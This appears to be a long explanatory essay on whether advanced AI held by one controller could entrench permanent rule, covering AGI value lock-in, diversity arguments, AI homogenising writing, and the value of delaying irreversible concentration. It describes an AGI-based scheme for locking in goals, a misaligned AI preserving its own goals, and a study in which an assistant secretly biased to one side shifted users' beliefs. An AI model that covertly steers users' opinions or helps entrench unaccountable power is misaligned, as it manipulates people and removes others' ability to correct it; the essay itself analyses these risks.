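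Outside rivals therefore undermine some regimes and not others. Besides spreading doubt, they can defeat a regime in war or take in people who flee it. A regime that ruled the world would face none of these threats.

Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. He worries that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become the excuse for such a government. In a later Econlib post (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, though he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

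### What a single AI controller could remove

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* sorts the forces that have ended such regimes into outside competition, resistance at home and the problem of succession, and argues that advanced AI could help a dictator counter each of them. Dividing them more finely gives this picture:

| What ended or softened past regimes | Example | What a sole controller of advanced AI might do |
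|---|---|---|
| Death of the leader | The Soviet Union, 1953 | Live much longer, or leave power to an AI with the same goals |
| Coup by insiders | Portugal, 1974 | Replace the insiders with AI |
| Popular revolt | Iran, 1979 | Use AI to watch and police the public |
| Foreign defeat | Nazi Germany, 1945 | Very little, because no rival is strong enough to attack |
| Economic failure | The Soviet Union, 1980s | Run a rich economy with AI, with no richer neighbour for comparison |
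| Changing beliefs | The Soviet leadership, 1980s | Control information, and design new minds that share its values |

The philosopher William MacAskill covers most of these in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines Stalin in the 1950s being able to upload his mind to a computer or train an AI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Nobody knows whether uploading a mind is possible, but an AI that pursues a dead leader's goals would serve the same purpose.

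MacAskill also doubts that a permanent dictatorship would look like *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which people secretly hate the regime. Most of the beings under such a dictatorship would probably be AI systems, whose makers would choose their preferences. Rulers might eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A government whose citizens all sincerely supported it would not need to spy on them. Controlling preferences is more speculative than AI policing, and it would take much longer to affect people who were already alive.

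Change could still come if the rulers quarreled, made a terrible mistake, or lost control of a misaligned AI. MacAskill expects mistakes and natural disasters to become rarer as AI gets better at prediction, and he points out that new inventions would stop upsetting the political order once there was little left to invent. Neither development would help a ruler much in the early years, when new technology would be arriving faster than ever.

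### How AI could hold values in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most detailed account of the mechanism. It defines a feature of the world as locked in when people could not have predicted its long-run outcome until some event greatly narrowed the possibilities. Under this definition, the rulers of a locked-in society could still redesign every city and rewrite every tax law, as long as nobody with power ever adopts values outside a narrow range.

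As MacAskill retells it, the argument starts with a dominant power that wants to preserve some constitution, which could be very complex. It would proceed as follows:

1. **Store the goals digitally.** The power trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal. The model's weights are a file, so they don't age or forget.
2. **Keep many copies.** It stores the weights in several places, so that no fire or attack can destroy them all.
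3. **Let the AI enforce the constitution.** Police and military AI obey it, stop anyone from building AI that doesn't, and take unclear cases to the AGI.
4. **Check for drift.** Working AI systems learn and change, so from time to time the power reloads the original and has it examine them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
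5. **Keep outsiders away.** Nobody else is strong enough to interrupt any of this.

Regularly comparing copies of a file makes it very durable. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a binary digit wrong between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the digit is lost only if at least two copies get it wrong, a chance of about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution built this way could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

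Preserving the file, however, is easier than getting the AGI's goals right in the first place. The plan assumes that the dominant power can give an AGI the goal it intends, which developers can't yet do reliably, and a vote among copies would preserve any mistake in the original. If the power failed without noticing, the same system could preserve the AI's own goals instead. The checks could also be manipulated, because an AGI reloaded after 500 years would know nothing about the intervening centuries, and whoever briefed it could influence its verdict.

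Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* (Cold Takes) that his own treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since written one, but its argument remains untested because nobody has run an AI-based institution for even ten years.

### How long a regime could last

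If a regime has the same chance h of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting t years is

(1 − h)ᵗ

| Yearly chance of collapse | Still standing after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.005% |

If regimes have a 5% risk of ending each year, half will be gone within 14 years. Cutting the annual risk to 0.1% would be a remarkable achievement, and more than a third of regimes would then last a thousand years. But a regime with a constant annual risk of even one in 100,000 would almost certainly end within a million years, so a regime can last forever only if its risk keeps falling.

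MacAskill thinks one group's values might become permanent, through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty years to prepare for the next forty, and so on. If its risk of falling is 10% in the first period and stays at 10% in each later, longer period, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods (10,230 years), but it will fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of never falling. On this view, a regime could pass the point of no return long before it had the technology to make itself permanent.

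Uncertainty about a regime's yearly risk of falling also makes its very long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI makes a regime completely secure and a 90% chance that it makes no difference, leaving the risk at 5% a year. The average risk in the first year is 4.5%, and a regime that faced that risk every year would almost certainly fall within a thousand years. But this regime has about a 10% chance of lasting that long, because AI may have made it completely secure.

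Estimates of the overall danger are much lower. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years averages about 0.5% a century, and 80,000 Hours puts the risk over roughly the next century below 1%. These are guesses, and they include the chance that nobody ever dominates the world, so they don't measure the risk if someone does. 80,000 Hours gives a dictator who has the necessary technology and tries to entrench his rule only a 5% chance of succeeding, partly because it expects other countries to resist. If one actor dominated the world, nobody could resist effectively, so the chance should be higher, though nobody can say by how much.

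### Why permanence is bad even if today's values seem good

A permanent tyranny would obviously be terrible. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that the philosopher Toby Ord ranks an inescapable dystopia alongside extinction, because either would end humanity's chance of a good future. It is less obvious what would be wrong with permanently enforcing decent values.

The history of slavery shows the danger of making one group's values permanent. In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery. Their regional meeting declined to act on it, and Quakers in the region did not forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. A conscientious ruler who asked respected moral authorities in 1688 which values to make permanent would have found very few who wanted to abolish slavery.

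The ghosts in MacAskill's comparison would have had the same problem. Madison, who owned slaves all his life, helped write the Constitution in 1787. It required people who escaped from slavery to be sent back, and it stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, a protection that could not be amended until then. An AGI that faithfully enforced the founders' agreement would have enforced these provisions too. Americans were able to abolish slavery in 1865 because they could amend the Constitution, though it also took a civil war.

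Slaves did not need later philosophers to tell them that something was wrong, though someone who doubts that there are moral facts may object to calling the past acceptance of slavery an error rather than a matter of taste that later changed. The people who decided to allow slavery did not suffer from it, and one group that fixed its values for everybody could easily harm others in the same way.

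Earlier generations all had serious moral blind spots, and the present one probably does too. Many philosophers think the treatment of farm animals is one. Wealth might not correct such errors. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that even a future of abundance could be a moral catastrophe, because few possible futures are truly excellent. If a set of values contains ten important judgements and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A society that can still change its values may eventually correct its mistakes.

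Change can also make things worse, as it did in Germany in 1933. MacAskill gives this as one reason people would be tempted by lock-in, since someone with good values might think it reckless to leave the future open to fascists. But fascists would find the same argument equally convincing. Confidence in one's own values is poor evidence that they are good enough to keep forever, and no one could undo a wrong decision to keep them.

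### Would the holder really freeze its values?

MacAskill accepts that a world dictator could give up power or reflect at length on what is right, perhaps with the help of superintelligent advisers. He thinks such reflection is less likely than in a free society, because moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in public, and a dictator would never have to. Dictators may also be unusually narcissistic or cruel. Even an open-minded ruler would need open-minded successors, and a small risk of getting a closed-minded one at each handover would soon add up.

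Values could become permanent even though they are hard to write down, because an AGI could be given values far too subtle for any written law, including instructions for revising them. A written constitution would leave more room for interpretation. "Respect human dignity" doesn't tell an AI what to do about a technology that nobody has imagined yet. Forethought's earlier work on world government suggested that a project's board would have the final say on what its AI's constitution meant, which would let the board reinterpret the document as times changed. If the rulers described their values badly, the mistake would probably be permanent, since enforcement would work just as well on the wrong text.

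A more serious problem for the case against a single actor is that several actors could lock in their values too. MacAskill suggests that two countries might sign a treaty and have AI enforce it indefinitely. They would need to verify that every police and military AI on both sides was loyal to the treaty, which would require much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights. They would have good reason to sign, because the treaty would spare them economic conflict or war. A stable balance of power could also lock in values without a treaty. If star systems are far easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles one first could keep it permanently.

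Requiring several powers to agree would probably exclude the most extreme values, since each could refuse terms it found intolerable. But it would not protect anyone left out of the talks. In March 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later constitutional amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war. About four million slaves would have borne the burden of that peace, and they had no vote. A few states ratified the amendment, but war broke out and it was never adopted.

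Some things may still be worth locking in. Germany's constitution has an "eternity clause" that forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Its drafters had seen Hitler use legal powers to destroy the Weimar Republic. The clause protects people's ability to change their minds about nearly everything else, and another article lets the German people replace the whole constitution by a free decision. A rule like this is much safer than a permanent answer to a disputed moral question, though whoever writes it could still be wrong about which freedoms matter.

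AI could also enforce temporary rules. An AGI that held a government to its constitution could hold it just as reliably to an expiry date, after which people would have to decide again. Expiry dates can work. The US Constitution barred Congress from banning slave imports before 1808, and Congress's ban took effect on 1 January of that year.

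## What is lost when one AI controller replaces many ways of living?

The four Quakers who protested against slavery in 1688 had recently arrived from Europe. They warned that people there would be shocked to hear that Quakers in Pennsylvania treated men like cattle. Having lived in a place without slaves probably helped them see what their neighbours had stopped noticing. If a single AI controller gave everybody the same laws, schools and advisers, people would have fewer chances to make such comparisons. Mistakes could then last a long time, even if the controller was willing to change its mind.

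### How variety reveals mistakes

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for variety in *On Liberty* (1859). In its third chapter, he argues that because people are fallible, there should be "different experiments of living" as well as different opinions. Anyone who doesn't injure others should be free to try out a way of life and prove its worth in practice. Argument alone can't settle whether families are happier when several of them raise their children together, for example, so some people have to try it while others watch.

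In a related argument, the economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in a 1945 essay that no planning office could collect in time all the details that individual businesses know. In his example, tin becomes scarce and its price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin without knowing why the price rose, and each knows its own business well enough to find a substitute. In a 1968 lecture Hayek added that competition also reveals facts nobody knew beforehand, such as which firm would make the best shoe. If people could tell in advance, there would be no point in letting firms compete.

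In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper advised governments to tackle particular evils one at a time and check the results. A government that rebuilds a whole society at once can't tell which of its changes caused a problem. Popper thought even a benevolent dictator would struggle to find out whether his policies worked, because people who fear him don't complain.

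These arguments depend on different conditions. Mill's requires independent people or communities that try different things, and others who can see the results. Hayek's also requires customers who can leave a bad supplier and rivals who can copy a good one. Popper's works under a single government, provided that people can criticise it and vote it out. A single AI controller could allow all of this, but it could also forbid it later, and nobody could remove the controller against its will.

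A hypothetical example shows why independence matters. Suppose a new way of organising society has a 20% chance of being an improvement, and it takes a generation to find out. A world that tries one idea at a time will need five generations on average to find a good one. If ten societies each try a different idea, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first generation is about 89%. If they copy one another so much that they try only two ideas between them, the chance falls to 36%. The drawback of trying ten ideas is that about eight of the societies spend a generation living with one that doesn't work, so it is very important that people can leave.

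### Does diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a well-known attempt to model the value of diversity mathematically in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They describe a simulation in which simple programs search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every program has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It looks that many places ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps reaches one. In a group, each program starts where the previous one stopped, so the group stops only at a point where every member would stop.

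Hong and Page compared the ten programs that did best alone with ten picked at random. With steps of up to 12 places, the best ten working together averaged 92.6 and the random ten averaged 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the scores were 93.5 and 96.1. The best programs tended to have similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that:

- no problem-solver ever makes a solution worse;
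- none of them can always find the best solution alone;
- whenever a solution is not the best, at least one of them can improve it;
- one of them has a better average performance than any other.

Under these conditions, a large enough random group will beat an equally large group of the best performers from a bigger pool.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argues that the theorem is wrong as stated because it also needs to assume that no two solutions have the same value. She says the repaired theorem is trivial, because the third condition already guarantees that all the problem-solvers together will find the best solution, while the group of "best performers" consists of copies of a single one. She illustrates this with six problem-solvers and a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six, while keeping the best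 fifty of ten thousand rolls will produce fifty copies of the top performer. The first group does better, but the comparison depends on copying problem-solvers, which an employer choosing among job applicants cannot do.

Thompson reproduced the simulation too, and found that groups with the maximum possible diversity did worse than the typical random group. She concludes that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, not of diversity. Choosing a random group also sacrificed very little ability, since in one of Hong and Page's runs the best program scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* argues that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when.

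Thompson's point about cloning is weaker for AI, because a developer can run a million copies of its best model, and the copies would probably share many blind spots. Hong and Page's intuition is therefore more relevant to a single AI project than to an ordinary employer, even if their theorem adds little to it.

The model is much less relevant to ways of living, because all the programs in it rank points in the same order. Monks and stockbrokers don't agree on what makes a life good in the way that engineers can usually agree on what makes an engine efficient. At most, the result supports the idea that diversity helps people find better ways to reach goals they already share. Mill went further and thought people could also learn from one another which goals were worth having.

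### Europe's many patrons

Mill believed that Europe had kept improving because its nations, classes and individuals were so unlike one another. Some modern historians stress its political division instead. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Joel Mokyr argues that rulers competed for talented people, and that a thinker in trouble with one government could find protection or a publisher elsewhere. A popular example of the benefits of division is Christopher Columbus, who sought support in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down, while his brother tried England and France. If one emperor had ruled all of Europe, his refusal could have ended the project.

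However, the Portuguese experts were right that Columbus had badly underestimated the distance to Asia. He survived because America was in the way. Because Europe was politically divided, he could take his mistaken plan to another ruler. That kind of second chance helps when neither the experts nor the planner know something important. In this case, it also led to the conquest of the Americas and the deaths of millions of people.

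Historians disagree about how much Europe's political division explains its early industrialisation. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as England until roughly 1800, and that coal and American colonies then did much to put England ahead. In *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011), Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong point out that division brought Europe frequent wars, while a united China had long periods of peace and a huge internal market. India was also divided for much of the eighteenth century, but it did not industrialise first.

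There is much better evidence that political division saved particular people and ideas than that it helped a continent grow, because there are too few cases to isolate its effect on growth. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris after fleeing England, and John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in exile in the Dutch Republic. If one AI controller had governed the whole world, neither could have escaped it by moving to another country.

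### Would one controller stagnate?

Allison Duettmann, who runs the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, applies this worry to AI in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*. She lists "institutional stagnation" among the dangers of a unipolar world. She argues that large institutions tend to expand their missions gradually until they stifle innovation. Her example is institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects in the United States.

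She mentions the boards only in passing and doesn't estimate how much good research they have prevented. They also exist for a serious reason. Congress passed the law behind them in 1974, after the public learned that government researchers had left hundreds of Black men in Alabama with untreated syphilis for decades. Since the United States has more than 2,000 such boards, they are a better example of one set of rules slowing many organisations than of one organisation stagnating. But a single AI controller might still cause stagnation in this way. A scientist who finds American rules too strict can now work with colleagues abroad, and the results may persuade American regulators to relax the rules. If one authority wrote the rules for everyone, nobody would see what happened without them.

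Duettmann's case for variety also includes an argument close to Hayek's. She favours prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, because they combine the local knowledge of many competing forecasters. She also observes that the public often finds faults in released models that the developers' own testers missed. A single project could get much of this benefit by releasing its models widely, but it would decide which models to release and which complaints to act on. Duettmann wants people to explore multipolar futures more, but doesn't claim to have shown that they are better. Her institute funds projects meant to bring such futures about, so she is not neutral.

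An advanced AI might also do much better than the planners Hayek had in mind. It could follow every factory's stock of tin in real time and ask every manager about possible substitutes. This weakens Hayek's 1945 argument considerably. His later argument holds up better, because some facts don't exist until people try something. Even with unlimited data about people who have never lived in a certain kind of community, an AI couldn't fully predict whether they would come to like it.

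A controller might hope to simulate the experiment instead, but in one small test, current AI was not good at simulating human variety. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to write metaphors, for example about their most boring class. They told AI models to imitate each writer, using details such as age, education and first language. The metaphors from the best simulation had only about 75% as much variety as those people wrote without AI. Future systems may do better, and imitating someone from a short questionnaire is a crude method. But a controller who relied on a simulation like this would underestimate how differently people respond.

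### Do shared AI models make people more alike?

AI could reduce variety without anyone intending it if millions of people take ideas from the same few models. Researchers usually test this by converting each person's text into numbers that represent its meaning, then scoring how similar the texts are.

Some of Dong and Yakura's writers saw five metaphors from OpenAI's GPT-4o before writing their own. Among native English speakers, this raised the average similarity score of the metaphors from 0.421 to 0.457. Other writers thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it, and their metaphors were about as varied as those of people with no help. Evaluators who didn't know which writers had used AI rated the metaphors that drew on AI suggestions as more fitting and better explained, by a little over 3 points out of 100. Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI suggestions,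 even though they made the group's metaphors less varied.

The extent to which AI makes people's work more alike varies widely between studies. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, analysed short essays by 247 people and found similarity scores of 0.735 for people without AI and 0.748 for people with one assistant. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared product ideas and found scores of 0.221 for students' ideas and at least 0.414 for GPT-4's. This gap is much larger partly because GPT-4 worked without people. The effect also depends on the task. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports that AI help narrowed the range of programmers' solutions to algorithm problems but had no significant effect on open-ended design.

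These results matter more to the case against a single controller if using several companies' models restores the variety. On this the evidence conflicts:

- **Product ideas.** None of the models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested was as varied as people. But when they combined 25 ideas from each of four companies' models, the set was about as varied as the human one.
- **Essays.** Kumar and colleagues gave some writers both Claude and ChatGPT, and their essays had a similarity score of 0.737, almost the same as without AI. But the two assistants also had different roles, so the benefit may have come from the roles and not from having two companies. The difference from a single assistant was also too small to rule out chance.
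- **Revisions.** Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. All three changed the essays in a similar direction, while the students' own revisions went in many directions.

Dong and Yakura say that spreading users across companies does not restore the lost variety. They found that each of three models fell short alone, but they didn't test what happens when people combine them. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, people in the one-assistant group got either Claude or ChatGPT at random, and the group's essays still became slightly more alike, which gives Dong and Yakura's claim some indirect support. Competition between companies may therefore help most when people use more than one company's assistant.

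A single developer could also try to make its model more varied. Terwiesch and colleagues found that assigning the AI random personas or design constraints closed most of the gap with people. Running more AI agents may not be enough, since *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) links less diverse ideas to having one agent lead the group.

There is less evidence about opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who let AI write much of their essay were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than those who had no AI. But they had chosen to rely on it heavily, so they may already have cared less about the question, and the essays don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI help steered writers towards the model's views.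 In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote about social media, some with an assistant secretly designed to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and what they later said they believed.

That last experiment comes closest to the earlier worry about one project supplying nearly everyone's AI adviser. The other experiments mostly show an accidental side effect in tasks that took minutes. This effect already occurs while many companies compete. The experiments don't show that people who share an AI will raise their children in the same way or vote for the same party.

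### Could one authority protect many ways of living?

The philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes how one authority might preserve variety. Nozick doubted that one community could be best for both Ludwig Wittgenstein and Elizabeth Taylor. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found whatever communities they like, however strict, as long as members are free to leave. A central authority stops communities from attacking one another and enforces the right to leave.

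An AI controller could be very good at preserving many ways of living. It could protect a small commune from a powerful neighbour, give every child an honest account of how other people live, and find a home for anyone who wanted to move. Bostrom similarly suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a diversity of societies.

A single AI controller might even preserve more variety than competition would. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in 1854, its leaders feared foreign domination. Within a few decades they had replaced its feudal domains with a central government, a conscript army and modern factories, much like those of the countries they feared. A community that prefers prayer or leisure to growth may not survive among ambitious rivals unless someone protects it. Peaceful copying also reduces variety, because everyone may settle too early on the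 best idea so far. Dong and Yakura cite experiments in which groups found better solutions when their members were only partly connected, so a wise controller might keep some communities apart for a while.

A controller can also learn from such variety without several independent governments, but its officials choose what to test and where. In 1980 the Chinese government opened special economic zones in Shenzhen and three other cities, tried market policies there, and later spread many of them across the country. The zones tested ways to make China richer under Communist rule, not whether it would do better without the Party. Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 Chinese policy experiments and reported in 2021 that most took place in areas richer than average, which can make a policy look better than it is.

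A single AI controller could have the same blind spot. It could allow and learn from many kinds of school and marriage while forbidding any experiment in living without the controller. People could leave any community they disliked, but they would still be under the controller's authority.

The history of French Protestants shows how much it matters whether a minority has power of its own. The Edict of Nantes in 1598 gave them freedom of worship in many places, and the king also let them keep dozens of fortified towns with their own garrisons. They lost these military rights in 1629, after a series of revolts, but kept their freedom of worship, which then depended on the king's goodwill. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685 and forbade Protestants to leave. About 200,000 still fled abroad, which they could do because the Dutch Republic, England and Prussia were outside his control.

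The fortified towns helped the Protestants protect their worship, but also helped them fight civil wars. Without some power of this kind, however, communities under one AI controller could only advise it. Their example might show that one of its policies was wrong, and an open-minded controller might listen. If it didn't, they could not make it drop the policy, and it could close down the communities whose success made it look bad. A controller that wanted them to be able to correct it would have to give some of them AI and chips that it could not take back, and the world would then no longer be strictly unipolar.

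## Is concentration harder to undo than dispersal?

A single AI controller could share its power, but only by giving up something that nobody could force it to give. Three rival developers, on the other hand, could merge within months if competition turned out to be too dangerous. Someone who isn't sure which arrangement is better might therefore want to keep the three for now. The reversibility asymmetry is the claim that a distributed world can still become concentrated later, while a concentrated one will rarely disperse again. As an argument about what to do, it goes like this:

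1. Nobody yet knows whether one actor with advanced AI would be more dangerous than several.
2. Several actors can merge later, or hand their power to a common authority, if that comes to look safer.
3. An actor that nobody can check has little reason to divide its power.
4. People will learn more about AI and how to govern it over the next few years.
5. So the world should stay distributed until they do.

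### Where the argument comes from

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* retells a similar quarrel among nineteenth-century socialists. Marxists wanted workers to seize the state, use it to transform society, and then let it wither away. Anarchists such as Pierre-Joseph Proudhon and Peter Kropotkin replied that concentrated power always reproduces itself, and that a workers' state would just create a new ruling class of officials. The state that Marxists later built in the Soviet Union did not wither away.

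Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, comes close to the anarchists' position in *All Watched Over* (2026). He wants people to build and deploy AI in ways that distribute its power from the start. Otherwise, he warns, "we may not be able to get to a decentralized future via centralized means". He doesn't make the other half of the argument, that several actors could still merge later.

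*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) goes further and calls the concentration of power through today's AI infrastructure "nearly impossible to reverse once established". This is too strong while several companies keep overtaking one another. Barak's own history of computing is a counterexample. In the 1960s, companies such as IBM made huge computers, and a group of Californian enthusiasts wanted small, cheap ones. IBM could not stop the personal computer that followed. Barak doubts that AI will shrink in the same way, however, because larger systems have so far been more capable. The claim that concentration is harder to undo than dispersal is much more plausible for an actor strong enough to stop everyone else.

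*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects that concentration alone does not establish that disempowerment would be permanent, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. That is a fair demand. The methods a regime could use to make itself permanent provide most of the explanation in a strictly unipolar world, but much less of it for a national project in a country that still has working courts and powerful neighbours.

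Some people argue that AI development will centralise sooner or later, so it is better to do so early and design the single project well. Forethought agrees that this would follow if centralisation were inevitable, but doubts that it is. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, for example, two projects can split the revenue equally and both make a profit.

### The value of waiting

Economists first worked on this problem for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how much people will value it later. A government that preserves a valley can still flood it for a reservoir in ten years, but it can't restore the old valley after flooding it. Preserving the valley is therefore worth something extra, because it lets the government act on what it learns in the meantime.

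This extra value is called quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes it as the value of the information that comes from delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, but not a dislike of risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that concentrating AI now has a 60% chance of turning out well, worth +10, and a 40% chance of turning out badly, worth −10. Staying distributed is worth 0. The expected value of concentrating now is

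0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

so it looks like the better choice. But suppose the world can instead wait, at a cost of 1, and find out which case it is in. If the news is good, it concentrates and gets 10. If the news is bad, it stays distributed and gets 0. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

If nobody learned anything by waiting, waiting would be worth only 1, because the world would bear the loss from waiting and then face the same gamble. The difference of 4 is the quasi-option value.

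*Metis AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to decisions made by AI systems, drawing on later work by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. They treated an irreversible commitment as destroying an option, so a decision-maker should demand much more than a positive expected value before making one. In the example, concentrating at once would be the better choice only if it had more than a 90% chance of turning out well.

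Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's result assumes information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption probably holds for some information about AI. In a few years, researchers may know whether automated research produces lasting leads, or how to find a hidden loyalty in a model. But waiting can't show how a particular group would behave with power that nobody could check, because the group would have to get that power first.

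### What could go wrong during the wait

The calculation also assumes that nothing terrible happens while the world waits. Let r be the chance that the distributed period ends in an irreversible disaster worth −30, such as a war or an engineered pandemic that kills most of humanity. Waiting is then worth

(1 − r) × 6 + r × (−30) − 1 = 5 − 36r

where 6 is the value of waiting, before its cost, if there is no disaster. Waiting loses its advantage over concentrating now once r is above about 8%. If the risk were 1% a year and everything else stayed the same, that would happen in the ninth year.

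Other things could go wrong too. Each row of this table changes one assumption in the original example, with x as the chance of the event:

| What happens during the wait | Value of waiting | Concentrating now is better if x is above |
|---|---|---|
| An irreversible disaster (−30) | 5 − 36x | 8% |
| A bad actor takes control anyway (−10) | 5 − 16x | 19% |
| AI spreads so widely that nobody can concentrate it later (0) | 5 − 6x | 50% |
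| Nobody learns anything useful (2) | 5 − 4x | 75% |

Smaller chances can add up. If at most one of these events can happen, and their chances from top to bottom are 3%, 5%, 10% and 20%, waiting is worth about 1.7, slightly less than concentrating now.

The result depends just as much on how bad a bad controller would be. If Ord is right that an inescapable dystopia is as bad as extinction, the bad case should also be worth −30. Concentrating now then has an expected value of −6, and waiting is better until r reaches about 31%. Two people could agree about the logic of quasi-option value and still disagree about whether to wait, because one puts r at 5% and the other at 40%. It is also easy to overestimate r, since it should include only disasters that concentrating would have prevented, and a single project could also produce a misaligned AI.

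*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that r would be very high once AI could invent new weapons and build better AI. It says that balances of power have lasted in the past when nobody could create new kinds of power quickly. With superhuman AI, the actors' abilities would keep changing, and whoever struck first might win. Preventing this could take such close surveillance of computers and factories that whoever ran it would hold the concentrated power it was meant to prevent. If this is right, the world can't wait for long, and the choice is between concentrating AI deliberately and letting the most ruthless actor do it.

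The post also questions whether a secure ruler would make his values permanent, because committing to a fixed future means giving up freedom, and people don't usually bar themselves from changing their minds. But that keeps only the ruler's own options open, since he could keep changing his mind about how everyone should live and still never let anyone replace him.

The post favours keeping power broadly distributed until AI becomes an existential threat, and prefers slowing down or pausing to either gamble. So even this defence of concentration supports waiting while AI is weak. The disagreement is about when to stop waiting, and the right moment would be hard to recognise.

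A distributed world could also become concentrated without anyone deciding that it should. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, thinks the incentives of a few organisations are already pushing the world towards concentration. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country might make a temporary lead permanent, for example by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulations in its favour. Keeping the choice between concentration and dispersal open may therefore take deliberate effort, such as blocking mergers or stopping the leader from shaping regulations.

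Several independent actors can put off concentrating power and still make other irreversible choices. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists a permanent world government among the things that AGI could lock in, along with the legal rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying large-scale settlement of space to keep options open. Rivals who feared losing out might find it hard to agree on a delay, whereas a single controller could decide to wait.

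### Copies that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Someone posted them online about a week later. Meta could ask websites to remove them, but it couldn't delete the copies that people had already downloaded. LLaMA was not very dangerous, but a developer couldn't take back a leaked model that could help almost anyone design a pandemic either.

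The claim that concentration is harder to undo than dispersal has a serious problem: it treats "distributed" as a single condition. Three companies that guard their model weights can later merge, stay separate or release their models, but once millions of people have the weights, nobody can restore the companies' exclusive control. If irreversibility is a reason for governments not to merge AI projects too early, it is also a reason for developers not to release dangerous models too early.

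Guarding the weights only delays the spread of advanced AI. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* warns that advanced AI could make extremely destructive weapons cheap, and notes that better algorithms quickly reduce the cost of training. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $12 million four years later. More people could then build it without stealing the weights, so r would probably rise over time.

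Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who supports open, decentralised AGI, worries in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* that people could take a shared system with carefully shaped goals and retrain it to serve "their own selfish or nasty goals instead". He still thinks the weaknesses of central control are much worse.

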